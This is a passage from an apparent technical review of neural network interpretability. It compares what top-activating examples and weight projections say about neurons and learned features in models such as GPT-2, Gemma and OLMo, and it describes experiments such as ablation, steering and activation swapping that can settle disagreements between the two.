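| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity in all ten layers. In layer 10, its purity was 0.29, against 0.55 for MaxAct*. Low purity means that text that doesn't fit the description also activates the feature strongly, which would be expected if a list of tokens leaves out triggers that depend on context. WeightLens led on responsiveness only from layer 12 onwards.

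WeightLens leads in clarity partly because it has already discarded every token that fails to activate the feature, and clarity tests whether sentences written from a description activate that feature. The example-based descriptions weren't filtered this way. Filtering them and scoring them again would help show how much of the lead comes from the filter.

The method also produces no description for about two-thirds of Gemma's features. Descriptions from examples tend to be poor for these features too, so examples might not have done much better. All these figures are for learned features and may not hold for neurons, because a polysemantic neuron may have no token that stands out from the rest.

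The check on single tokens can also remove a real trigger. A feature in layer 3 of Gemma fires on plotting commands in Python code. It has a strong connection from a layer 2 feature for words like "plots" and "plotted", but "plots" alone doesn't activate the layer 3 feature. So WeightLens drops the word and keeps "receptor", which activates the feature and also appears in many of its top-activating examples. The resulting description is accurate but leaves out the plotting code.

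Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, to recover triggers that depend on context. It runs the model on text and calculates how much each earlier token contributed through attention. One layer 12 feature fires on various nouns with no obvious common subject. The attention contributions come from words such as "this", "former" and "latter", which mark the noun as a particular thing. Neither the highlighted nouns nor the feature's direct weights show this dependence on earlier words.

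CircuitLens needs a corpus, but weights can partly make up for a small one. With samples from 24 million tokens, its descriptions of Gemma features had an average clarity of 0.43 and purity of 0.45. Adding the tokens from WeightLens raised clarity to 0.51 and purity to 0.49.

### Reading a vector in the wrong vocabulary

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction means the same thing in the neuron's layer as at the output. Nothing in a transformer guarantees this, and the assumption is especially doubtful in early layers.

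Suppose the residual stream has two entries, and the unembedding vector for "cat" is (0, 1). An early neuron writes (1, 0), and a later neuron responds to (1, 0) by writing (0, 1). The early neuron's projection onto "cat" is 0, yet its firing makes "cat" more likely. If an unrelated token has the unembedding vector (1, 0), that token will rank first among the early neuron's projections. The early neuron raises that token's logit directly, but later layers may cancel the change.

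Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the model's output tokens, so a list of promoted tokens describes only a small part of what such a feature does. Adding promoted tokens to the WeightLens descriptions lowered their clarity in all ten layers, but this is weak evidence against the lists because clarity measures what triggers a feature, not what effects it has.

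The same problem can affect input weights in late layers. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma fires on forms of the word "all", but the top tokens in its embedding projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Much of its input comes from a feature in layer 18 whose own projection gives "All", "all" and "ALL". Tracing the connection back to this earlier feature correctly identifies what the layer 20 feature responds to.

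One can compare a neuron's weight vector with the output vectors of earlier neurons instead of with tokens, if those neurons already have reliable labels. One can also train a translation from each layer's directions to those of the output. But training it requires running the model on text, so the translation may reflect what usually occurs together in that text.

### Changing confidence without promoting a token

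Some neurons have a large effect that vocabulary projection can't show, even in the last layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. These neurons have unusually long weight vectors, but their output vectors barely change the differences between logits. Training usually penalises large weights, so these weights would probably have shrunk if the neurons had no effect.

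Some neurons act through the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. In a simplified example, the residual stream is a vector with three entries, and normalisation scales it to length 5. After scaling, the first entry is the logit for "cat", the second is the logit for "dog", and the unembedding matrix ignores the third.

| Residual stream | After normalisation | Probability of "cat" against "dog" |
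|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | 73% |
| (4, 3, 12) | (1.54, 1.15, 4.62) | 60% |

A neuron that adds 12 to the third entry has a projection of zero on both tokens. But it makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other two entries. The model becomes less confident in "cat" but still ranks it first. In a real model the projections are small instead of exactly zero, so sorting them still produces a list of top tokens, but that list gives almost no information about the neuron's main effect.

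To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the calculation with the scaling factor of the final normalisation fixed at its original value. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect on loss.

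The weights do contain the information needed to find these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues split GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. The last dozen or so have almost no effect, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to those. One can therefore identify candidates by calculating how much of each output vector lies in the ignored directions:

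ρ = length of the part in the ignored directions / length of the whole vector

In the example above, ρ is 1. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effects depended most on normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models. So the error comes from vocabulary projection, and a different calculation on the same weights corrects it. That calculation still doesn't show when the neuron fires. Experiments with repeated text showed that entropy neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues a sequence repeated from earlier in the text, which limits the loss if the continuation is wrong.

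Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from ordinary word frequencies. A reader who looks for a shared subject in such a neuron's top tokens could easily dismiss the list as noise.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed the normalisation itself in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced its variable scaling factor with a constant in one part of GPT-2 at a time, training the model further after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text nearly as well as the originals, and their entropy neurons had become inactive, as the proposed mechanism implies. The largest model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences containing tokens absent from the text used for the extra training.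 Losing the entropy neurons' effect might have caused this, but so might the unfamiliar tokens.

Baroni and colleagues also measured the error that normalisation causes when one calculates a component's direct effect on the logits with a fixed scaling factor. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. In the version without normalisation, it was zero. The error is probably much smaller for most single neurons, since fixing the factor made no significant difference for the random neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested.

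### Do weights have a meaning without data?

In 2025, researchers debated on an online forum whether interpretability should begin with activations or with weights. The argument against starting with activations was that they reflect the structure of the data as well as that of the model. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but in its training data the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. The model's activations will trace the curve even though the model doesn't use it.

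In another example from the debate, ten neurons together approximate x², and later layers use only one weighted sum of their activations. Someone who studies each neuron's activations might find that one fires when x is above 2 and another when x is below −1. Both descriptions would be correct, but to see the square, one has to look at how the output weights combine the neurons.

Feature D of the toy neuron supports this argument. But it applies to activations collected from existing text, not to every experiment that runs the model. Running the model on a new text with D but not B would expose the mistake without anyone reading the weights. Weights can also have structure that plays no part in the model's behaviour, such as E's weight and the connection from "IN" to "utions".

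The reply in the debate was that weights mean nothing until one knows what their inputs stand for. The weights of a classifier that separates A from B don't show whether it is safe to use unless one knows what A and B are, because the same weights could be safe for one problem and dangerous for another. A model that works well must carry some information about its training data in its weights, but it can lose any information that doesn't improve its performance.

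In a language model, this objection is weaker for neurons that read directly from the embeddings or write directly to the logits, because they can be labeled from tokens, without a corpus. It is stronger in the middle of the model, where labels have to come through earlier layers. WeightLens could pass them on successfully for only a minority of features in Gemma and Llama.

Knowing what both ends of a connection stand for is not enough to tell whether the connection matters. Turner and colleagues knew the tokens at both ends, "IN" and "utions", but they needed the training text to find out that one never follows the other.

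## On which neurons do the two methods give different accounts?

One way to compare the two methods is to check whether a neuron promotes the token that came next in its top-activating example. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, did this for all 65,536 plain ReLU neurons of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they projected the output vector onto the vocabulary, took the highest-ranking token, and compared it with the token that followed the training passage that activated the neuron most.

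The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 onwards, the share of matches rose quickly to 3.5%, or about 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. A token picked at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time. That baseline is too low because some tokens are far more common than others. "The" makes up roughly one in 20 English words, so a neuron whose top token is "the" would match about one time in 20 by chance. Pairing each output vector with another neuron's top example would give a fairer baseline.

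The test is also very strict, since it depends on one token and one example. Geva and colleagues therefore took the 100 output vectors that favoured a single token most strongly, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16, and looked at the top 50 examples for each. For 46 of the vectors, at least one of the 50 examples continued with the promoted token. For one neuron, "part" followed 92% of the examples, such as "owing in large". For another, "jail" followed only 4%.

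Early layers lack matches even though their top examples are clear. Graduate students read the top 25 passages for 160 neurons and found a recurring pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the passages often just ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". Geva and colleagues suggest that early layers may use directions differently from the output, so that projecting these layers' output vectors onto the vocabulary doesn't work.

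Both accounts can be right even when they don't match. The suppression neurons described earlier fire just before the words they make less likely, so the tokens they promote shouldn't match the words that follow. A single neuron also has little effect on the prediction. In at least 68% of passages, the token that a layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared whole descriptions instead of single tokens. They took 100 sparse autoencoder features (not neurons) from Gemma 2 2B, each with one description based on its top-activating examples and one based on the vocabulary projection of its output vector. Reading the pairs by hand, they sorted them into four groups:

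| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The promoted tokens suggest a broader concept than the examples | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only descriptions that had passed their tests of trigger and effect. This should have removed many wrong descriptions, so disagreements are probably more common in practice. The comparison also can't reveal a contradiction about the trigger, because the second description comes only from the output side.

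The two accounts differ in three ways for the neurons and features that researchers have examined individually. Both can be right about different things, one can be a coarser version of the other, or they can contradict each other about the same thing.

### Both accounts are right about different things

A simple case is the feature mentioned at the beginning, which fires on business competition and promotes "war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues read it as a feature for competition that people describe as war.

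Only the combined reading predicts that the feature should fire on "the two supermarkets have started a price" and make "war" more likely there, but should not fire on a report of a battle. Testing such predictions is important because people can find a link between almost any two subjects. Another feature fires on political events and milestones and promotes words for days, weeks and months. It might help the model write "election day" or give the date of an event. The two descriptions don't show which, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues count them as making sense together.

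Feature 91 of a transcoder for layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "on" and on certain verbs, a trigger too common to be informative. To find the feature's effect, Golimblevskaia and colleagues let the model continue the texts that activate it and calculated how much it contributed to each new token. After "work in this direction shall be conducted on", the model wrote "the basis of the results", and the feature contributed to "the basis". In another text, ending in "is proposed", the feature contributed to "based on" in the next sentence.

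The feature seems to fire where a text is about to state what something is based on, and to help produce the phrase that says so. All four published examples are scientific prose, so the feature may be limited to that style. This account of its effect comes from running the model, not from the weights alone. A vocabulary projection could at best have listed separate tokens such as "basis", without showing that the feature helps produce a phrase over several steps.

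Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that features in this layer often link a word to its usual continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". Late layers have to predict the next word, so we should expect what a unit detects there to differ from what it promotes.

Neuron 10900 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B promotes "these". Its strongest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens is at the end of a sentence about social media tools that "come and go at the drop of a hat". The next token is a full stop. Nothing in this example suggests that the neuron promotes "these", and a reader might guess that it responds to social media or to things that change quickly.

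The neuron's gate vector points towards "today" and "nowadays", and both its gate and input vectors point away from "these". According to Gerstner and Schütze, the neuron therefore fires when the model is likely to write "today" or "nowadays" but not "these". It then promotes "these", which could begin the phrase "these days". Such a phrase would fit the sentence about social media, although the writer ended it without one. Geva and colleagues' comparison would count this neuron as a mismatch, because the next token is a full stop, not "these".

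In Gerstner and Schütze's scheme of six weight classes, the neuron counts as conditional depletion. The name is confusing because the neuron promotes "these", but "depletion" refers to the direction against "these", which the neuron detects and then opposes. The neuron is close to the boundary with plain depletion, since the cosine between its gate and output vectors is −0.4992 and the cutoff is −0.5.

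Neuron 4101 in the same layer fires on "YouTube", and "YouTube" is the top token for its gate and input vectors. But its output vector strongly suppresses "YouTube" and promotes "views", "channels" and words beginning with "subscrib". The neuron probably helps predict what comes after the name, which is rarely the name again, though someone who read only the output vector might call it an anti-YouTube neuron.

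Neuron 5372 in layer 30 fires on "Massachusetts", where "Institute" is a likely next word, but its output vector promotes "natural" and suppresses tokens beginning with "inst". These facts seem to conflict until one considers the sign of the activation. The gate vector responds to "institute", so the gate opens, but the input vector points away from "institute", so the input product is negative. This makes the activation negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, which makes "Institute" more likely. In a gated neuron, one has to know the sign of the activation in an example before comparing that example with the promoted tokens.

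Gerstner and Schütze describe their analysis of the YouTube and Massachusetts neurons as quick and informal. They chose neuron 10900 for a closer look partly because a few tokens stand out clearly in its vocabulary projection. All three neurons are in the last few layers. For most other neurons, the two accounts are probably harder to reconcile.

### One account is coarser than the other

Neuron 2461 is in layer 1 of the weight-sparse model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested on simple stories. Its value before the nonlinearity averages −2.0. This value is highest, between 3.5 and 3.9, on "announced", "whispered", "said" and other speech verbs, and lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, mainly on "is" and "are". From these examples, one would call the neuron a speech-verb detector.

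The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed weights one at a time, as described earlier, and had a language model write a rule for where each one matters. They analysed the 20 with the strongest effects, because the effects of the other 66 were too small to measure reliably. This is evidence from running the model with changed weights, so it isn't weights-only. They sorted the 20 weights into five roles:

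| Role | Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Activate on speech verbs | 6 | "said", "roared", "whispered" |
| Suppress on mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Suppress on modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to particular words | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The most useful detail the weights add is the suppression of mental verbs. "She thought" appears in much the same places in a story as "she said", so a neuron for speech verbs might easily fire on both, but the negative weights would prevent this. The top-activating examples can't show this suppression because they include only texts on which the neuron fires. The lowest activations don't show it either, since "is" and "are" fill that list.

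Those two words probably matter least. The model's nonlinearity is GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, which turns an input of −2 into about −0.05 and an input of −7 into practically zero. The neuron is already almost off at its average value, so pushing it down to −7 on "is" barely changes its output. Suppression makes a difference only where the neuron would otherwise have fired.

The five roles are not equally well supported. The rule for the modal verbs scored 0.27, far below the threshold of 0.75 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use. Restoring the weight only at "would" and "could" undid 27% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it everywhere else undid 73%, so most of the weight's effect is at other words. The two researchers keep the label because it fits the neighbouring weights, which is a weak reason.

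The "as" weight has the opposite problem. Restoring it only where its rule holds undid 122% of the damage, so the model did slightly better than the original. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present this as one of their strongest results, but elsewhere they treat values above 100% as numerically unreliable.

They also suggest that the punctuation weights explain much of the low activation on "is" and "are", which tend to come one or two tokens after a comma or full stop. A neuron receives input only from the residual stream at its own position, so attention would have to carry information about the punctuation to those later tokens. The best-supported interpretation is that the neuron fires on speech verbs and not on verbs of thinking, and that punctuation has some influence on its activation.

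Examples can also produce a label that is too narrow. Neuron 8607 in layer 25 of OLMo-7B fires on "Paris", but the vocabulary projections of its gate, input and output vectors all contain words about cities in general. The negative side of the output vector corresponds to places that aren't cities, such as villages and national governments. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the gate and input vectors separately detect whether the text is about a city. If the gate opens but the input product is negative, the neuron promotes other readings, such as "Paris" meaning the French government.

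On this account, "Paris" is just one of the neuron's triggers. The label's accuracy is easy to check by running the model on sentences about Lima or Oslo. Testing the idea about governments would require comparing the activation's sign when "Paris" means the city with its sign when "Paris" means the government.

### The accounts contradict each other

Sometimes the examples and the weights lead to incompatible claims about what causes activation. Feature 8684 of a transcoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, discussed earlier, fires on forms of "all", but its embedding projection gives unrelated tokens such as "Penh". The examples are right in this case, because those tokens don't activate the feature.

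Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced the feature's input on the prompt "The team completed all". The embedding of "all" contributed most (8.91), followed by a layer 18 feature for the same word (8.03). So "all" drives the feature, even though the direct projection ranks unrelated tokens above it.

The "when" neuron, number 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, promotes "when" if its activation is negative. Its most negative activation, −6.14, is at the last word of "puts you on multiple webpages at", where "when" can't come next. The text continues with "as soon as", which doesn't fit after "at" either.

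Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a program paraphrased a text that originally read "at once". "Once" can mean "as soon as" or "when", so a program that replaces words with synonyms could have wrongly replaced it with either. They also found what looks like another paraphrase of the same text online, with the words "at when". Many of the neuron's other strongly negative activations also occur on the word "at", in sentences that call for "at once".

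If the model saw enough text like this in training, "when" was a sensible prediction after "at", and the two accounts agree after all. One online copy is weak evidence that it did. OLMo's training text is public, so searching it for "at when" would be a better test.

### An unresolved case: the "again" neuron

Neuron 9634 in OLMo-7B's last layer is the hardest case that Gerstner and Schütze describe. It appeared earlier, with the signs of its input and output vectors both flipped, as an example of a neuron that needs four lists of examples. Flipping both doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. The signs below follow Gerstner and Schütze's original analysis.

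The neuron's output vector points away from the word "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. The gate vector also points away from "again", while the input vector points towards it. The cosine between the gate and input vectors is −0.72, so their dot products with the residual stream should usually have opposite signs. The activation should therefore usually be negative when the gate is open, but it is often positive.

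| Gate product | Input product | Activation | Effect on "again" | Share if inputs were random | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be strong | Less likely | 12% | Often punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be strong | More likely | 38% | No evident link to "again" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, weak | More likely | 38% | Words such as "once", where "again" could follow |
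| Negative | Negative | Positive, weak | Less likely | 12% | No examples described |

The shares for random inputs follow from the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of −0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 136 degrees, so both products are positive in a wedge of 44 degrees. That is 12% of a full circle, so even random inputs would produce this combination about one time in eight. Real inputs also aren't random, so the cosine between weight vectors is a poor guide to how often a neuron fires in a particular way.

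The published cosines also suggest why the positive activations have little to do with "again". When the gate is wide open, Swish changes its value very little, and the activation is close to the plain product of the two readings. As in a bilinear layer, that product can be rewritten. With g and i for the gate and input vectors, both scaled to length 1, and x for the residual stream:

(g · x)(i · x) = ¼ × [(g + i) · x]² − ¼ × [(g − i) · x]²

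The product is positive when the stream lies more along g + i, which captures what the two vectors share, than along g − i, which captures how they differ. The output vector has a cosine of 0.72 with g and −0.85 with i, so its cosine is 0.85 with g − i but only −0.18 with g + i. The vectors g and i differ mainly in their "again" component, which nearly cancels in their sum.

Strong positive activations must therefore depend mostly on something other than "again". Projecting g or i separately wouldn't show what it is, because "again" dominates both, but projecting their sum might. If "meanwhile" and "instead" ranked highest, the weights and the examples would give the same account of the positive side.

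Gerstner and Schütze propose that the neuron prevents the model from predicting "again" where similar words such as "meanwhile" fit better. This is plausible for the positive activations, since they directly suppress "again".

The strong negative activations are harder to explain. The most negative one, −3.48, is at "door" in a passage about the areas of a doorjamb, just before "often". Here the neuron makes "again" more likely for no apparent reason. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that, because of superposition, a combination of unrelated concepts can happen to point away from "again", and the neuron would then correct this accidental signal.

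The hypothesis is untested. Gerstner and Schütze planned ablation experiments but didn't include any in the paper. A simpler explanation is that the strong negative activations could be a harmless side effect of a neuron that is useful elsewhere. If "again" is already very unlikely after "door", making it slightly more likely hardly improves the prediction. Setting the neuron to zero on just these passages would help distinguish the two explanations. The model's predictions should get worse if the neuron corrects a real error and stay about the same if it doesn't.

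The weak negative activations make more sense. At "once", the model already leans slightly towards "again" before the last MLP layer. This makes the gate product slightly negative and the input product positive. The activation is therefore slightly negative and reinforces "again", although the neuron's weights put it in the depletion class.

Other work shows that nearly closed gates matter in general. Kong and colleagues removed the negative gate products of selected neurons in three models, which damaged the models' grammar. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examined ten gated models and found that an MLP layer on average cancels 15–46% of a direction already in the residual stream. Much of this cancellation comes from neurons that would strengthen the direction with an open gate but weaken it when the gate is slightly negative. The "again" neuron does the opposite, strengthening with a slightly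 negative gate what it would weaken with an open one. These results make the mechanism at "once" more credible, but they concern many neurons at a time and don't test this one.

Gerstner and Schütze offer no explanation for two other OLMo-7B neurons. Neuron 3143 in layer 30 fires on "Philippines", but its gate vector responds to words such as "officials" and "researchers", and its input vector is related to words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". Neuron 10424 in layer 31 fires on "Paris", but all three of its weight vectors are related to the word "score".

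They noticed some of their neurons because of a strong response to a particular name, so the name may be only one of several triggers. For example, news reports from the Philippines may often quote officials, and the neuron might respond to that kind of text and not to the country. Alternatively, either neuron could be polysemantic, with a vocabulary projection that shows only one of its meanings. A simple first test would be to replace "Philippines" with "Norway" in the same sentences, and then remove the reference to officials.

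### What to check when the accounts differ

The cases above suggest which explanation to try first.

| Symptom | Likely kind of conflict | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The promoted tokens could naturally follow the text in the examples | Both right: trigger and effect differ | Write new text that fits both descriptions, and see whether the neuron fires and raises those tokens |
| The neuron seems to suppress the word that should come next | Both right, but possibly with the wrong sign | Find the sign of the activation in each example, and reverse the list of promoted tokens if it is negative |
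| Every example fits a simple label, but some input weights are strongly negative | The examples give a coarser account | Test closely related words, such as "thought" for a neuron that fires on "said" |
| The examples contain one name, but the weights point to a whole category | The examples give a narrower account | Test other members of the category |
| The top tokens from the input weights don't activate the neuron | Contradiction: the projection is probably misleading | Trace the input through earlier layers and attention |
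| The promoted word would be ungrammatical after the examples | Apparent contradiction: the training text may be unusual | Search the training text for the odd phrase |
| The activation often has a sign that the gate–input cosine makes unlikely | Contradiction about the trigger | List examples separately for each combination of signs, and project the sum of the gate and input vectors |
| The examples and all the weight vectors concern unrelated subjects | Contradiction, or a neuron with several meanings | Change one part of the example text at a time, then split the weight vectors into components |

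## Which account predicts better, and how can a disagreement be settled?

Single cases like the "again" neuron show that the two accounts can conflict, but not which one is right more often. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them on 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B (80 from each layer) and 9,600 sparse autoencoder features from three models. They obtained several descriptions of each neuron or feature and separately tested each description on what activates it and on what it does to the model's output.

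### One test for triggers and one for effects

In the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five neutral ones. Each sentence's score is the unit's highest activation on any of its tokens, and the description passes if the first five sentences have the higher average score. For example, if the description is "names of months" and the five sentences meant to activate the unit score 6, 0, 5, 7 and 0, their average is 3.6. If the neutral sentences average 0.6, the description passes. It would also pass if the averages were 0.7 and 0.6, because the size of the difference doesn't matter.

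A useless description of a neuron should pass about half the time, since the two groups of sentences are equally likely to produce the higher activation. The chance level is lower for a learned feature because it often stays at zero on all ten sentences, and a tie counts as a failure.

For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues held the unit at a high activation at every token while the model continued three short openings, such as "I think". They used four activation strengths, which gave 12 continuations of up to 25 tokens each, and did the same with two other units picked at random. They then gave another language model the description and all three sets, and it picked the set that matched. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

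These are the results of the input test for the Llama neurons:

| What the description was written from | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6% |
| Top-activating examples, best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection of the output vector | 71.2% |
| Tokens whose logits changed most under steering | 74.0% |
| Examples and vocabulary projection | 86.7% |
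| Examples and steered tokens | 87.2% |
| All three together | 86.2% |

The order reversed on the output test, where descriptions from the vocabulary projection or from steering did better than those from examples, including the ones by Choi and colleagues. Across all the models, the gaps in both directions were often large, up to 15–30 percentage points. Effects were hard to describe with any method. For units in MLP layers, the best descriptions passed only 45–50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their units harder to steer.

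Combining the sources helped most for learned features. In Gemma 2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6–10 points on both tests. For the Llama neurons, adding output-side evidence raised the input score by less than two points. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues still scored higher, as expected, since their pipeline selects each description for how well it predicts activations.

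The 71.2% applies only to projections of the output vector, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues were predicting each neuron's trigger from a description of its effect. This better-than-chance result suggests that triggers and effects often concern related subjects. It doesn't show how well the input and gate weights would predict triggers, and the evidence on that is mixed. ROTATE's descriptions won most direct comparisons with example-based ones, but under rules that favoured long lists of themes. WeightLens's descriptions of learned features scored higher than example-based ones on clarity and lower on purity.

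The output test also favors the weight-based account, because steering a neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, and the projection is computed from that same vector. This is fair if the question is what the vector does, but the test may use activations far higher than any the neuron reaches on ordinary text.

By default, top-activating examples are the better guide to what triggers a neuron, and output weights are the better guide to its effect. When the two accounts conflict on a particular neuron, average results across neurons help little, and an experiment is needed to settle the disagreement.

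### Four experiments on the toy neuron

There are four main experiments. One can write new text on which the accounts predict different activations, ablate the neuron, steer it, or swap its activation between two inputs. The toy neuron from the beginning is simple enough to show what each of them can decide. Its formula was:

activation = max(0, 3A + 2B + 0.5E − 1)

Each unit of the neuron's activation lowers the logit of token b by 1. Three people explained the neuron as "B or D", "mainly A" and "makes b less likely", where B means that the current token is b.

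The first test should be to run the model on new text, because this takes little effort and needs no change to the model. The text has to separate things that usually occur together, or both accounts will predict the same result.

| The new text contains | "B or D" predicts | "Mainly A" predicts | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | Fires | Weak or silent | 1 |
| D without B | Can't say | Silent | 0 |
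| B without D | Can't say | Weak or silent | 1 |
| A alone | Silent | Fires | 2 |

The second and third rows show that B matters and D doesn't. No number of excerpts from the original corpus could have shown this. The last row adds the trigger that was missing from that corpus.

Ablation tests the third person's claim. On text with B alone, setting the neuron to zero should raise b's logit by 1 and multiply the odds of b by about 2.7. On text with only D or E, the neuron is already at zero, so ablating it changes nothing and doesn't measure its effect.

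Steering sets the neuron's activation directly, so it works on text that doesn't contain the trigger. Forcing the activation to 4 on neutral text should divide the odds of b by about 55. In the table of possible inputs at the beginning, 4 was the highest activation, reached when A and B occur together. Forcing the neuron to 40 would make b vanish from the model's output, but it would only show what the output vector can do at a strength the neuron never reaches.

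Swapping activations between texts avoids that problem because it uses only values the neuron actually takes. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on text with A alone and 1 on text with B alone. If we replace the 1 with the 2, the logit of b should fall by another 1. The swap also shows how little information a neuron passes on. Later layers receive only its activation times a fixed vector, so its output for A is the same as it would be for a B that counted twice as much.

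After these experiments, one still has to count how often A and B occur in ordinary text. In the corpus used earlier to weight the connections, A occurred without B on 10 tokens and B without A on 100, so B accounts for most of the firing. Each of the three people had part of a good description, which would be "fires on the token b, and twice as strongly on the rarer A; makes b less likely to come next".

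### Explanations that scored well and failed

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied two of these experiments to OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It started with 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the best the pipeline had produced.

For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The neurons fired on 64% of these phrases. GPT-3.5 also judged text on which the neurons did fire, and only 50% of it fit the explanations. The average F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but missed Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, supposedly for four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

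Randomly assigned explanations scored 0.00, so the real ones carried some information. The test was also strict, since it counted any activation above zero as firing. GPT-2's neurons are slightly positive on a lot of text, so an explanation of a neuron's strong activity is penalized for not predicting the weak activity too. However, this strictness can't explain a miss on "Thursday".

The second experiment replaced activations from one prompt with those from another. For example, the model is given "The year after 2023 is", but with activations taken from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If those activations carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The paper used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capitals. It replaced the activations of groups of neurons, from the top 1% up to all of them, and chose the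 groups by their explanations, by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, or at random.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation did about as well as the random ones, and only those chosen by explanations about numbers did better. The neurons chosen by their activations did far better than either group, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So activations on text were enough to find neurons with a causal role, but that information was lost when GPT-4 turned the activations into a sentence.

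If a swap doesn't change the answer, though, the explanation isn't always wrong. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on every year. Swapping its activations between 2023 and 2000 replaces an 8 with an 8, so the answer can't change, even though "fires on years" is right. Testing that explanation requires swapping in an activation from text without a year. Swapping one year for another tests the stronger claim that the neuron encodes which year it is.

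The paper found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour, but that result has not held up in newer models.

### Labels compared with measured roles

Arora and colleagues released their study of circuits in the neuron basis in January 2026. Besides the verb task described at the beginning, they tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They estimated each neuron's contribution to the answer from its activation and from how strongly the output depends on it, then looked up the neuron's label in the collection by Choi and colleagues. This allows a comparison between example-based labels and a measure of what the neurons do.

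For the Dallas question, 257 neurons made a sizeable contribution. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Then they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

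This is encouraging, but they chose the 23 neurons partly because the labels made sense, so it doesn't show that labels usually match effects. Some of the labels fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a label about words ending in "un".

The clearest result concerns a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23. Its label describes the word "is" in text that refers to state capitals. On most of the 50 questions, setting this neuron's activation alone to between zero and twice its natural strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The label describes only where the neuron fires, but that is clearly related to its effect on the answer.

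The labels did much worse on addition. Arora and colleagues gave the model every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and, for each of the ten digits, found neurons that contribute only when the answer ends in that digit. The best neuron for the digit 1 separated matching sums from the rest almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999 where 0.5 is chance, but its label is about the word "and" before lists. They also searched for neurons that track other remainders, such as the remainder after division by 3 or 7, and found almost none, so the last-digit neurons are unlikely to have turned up by chance in a large search.

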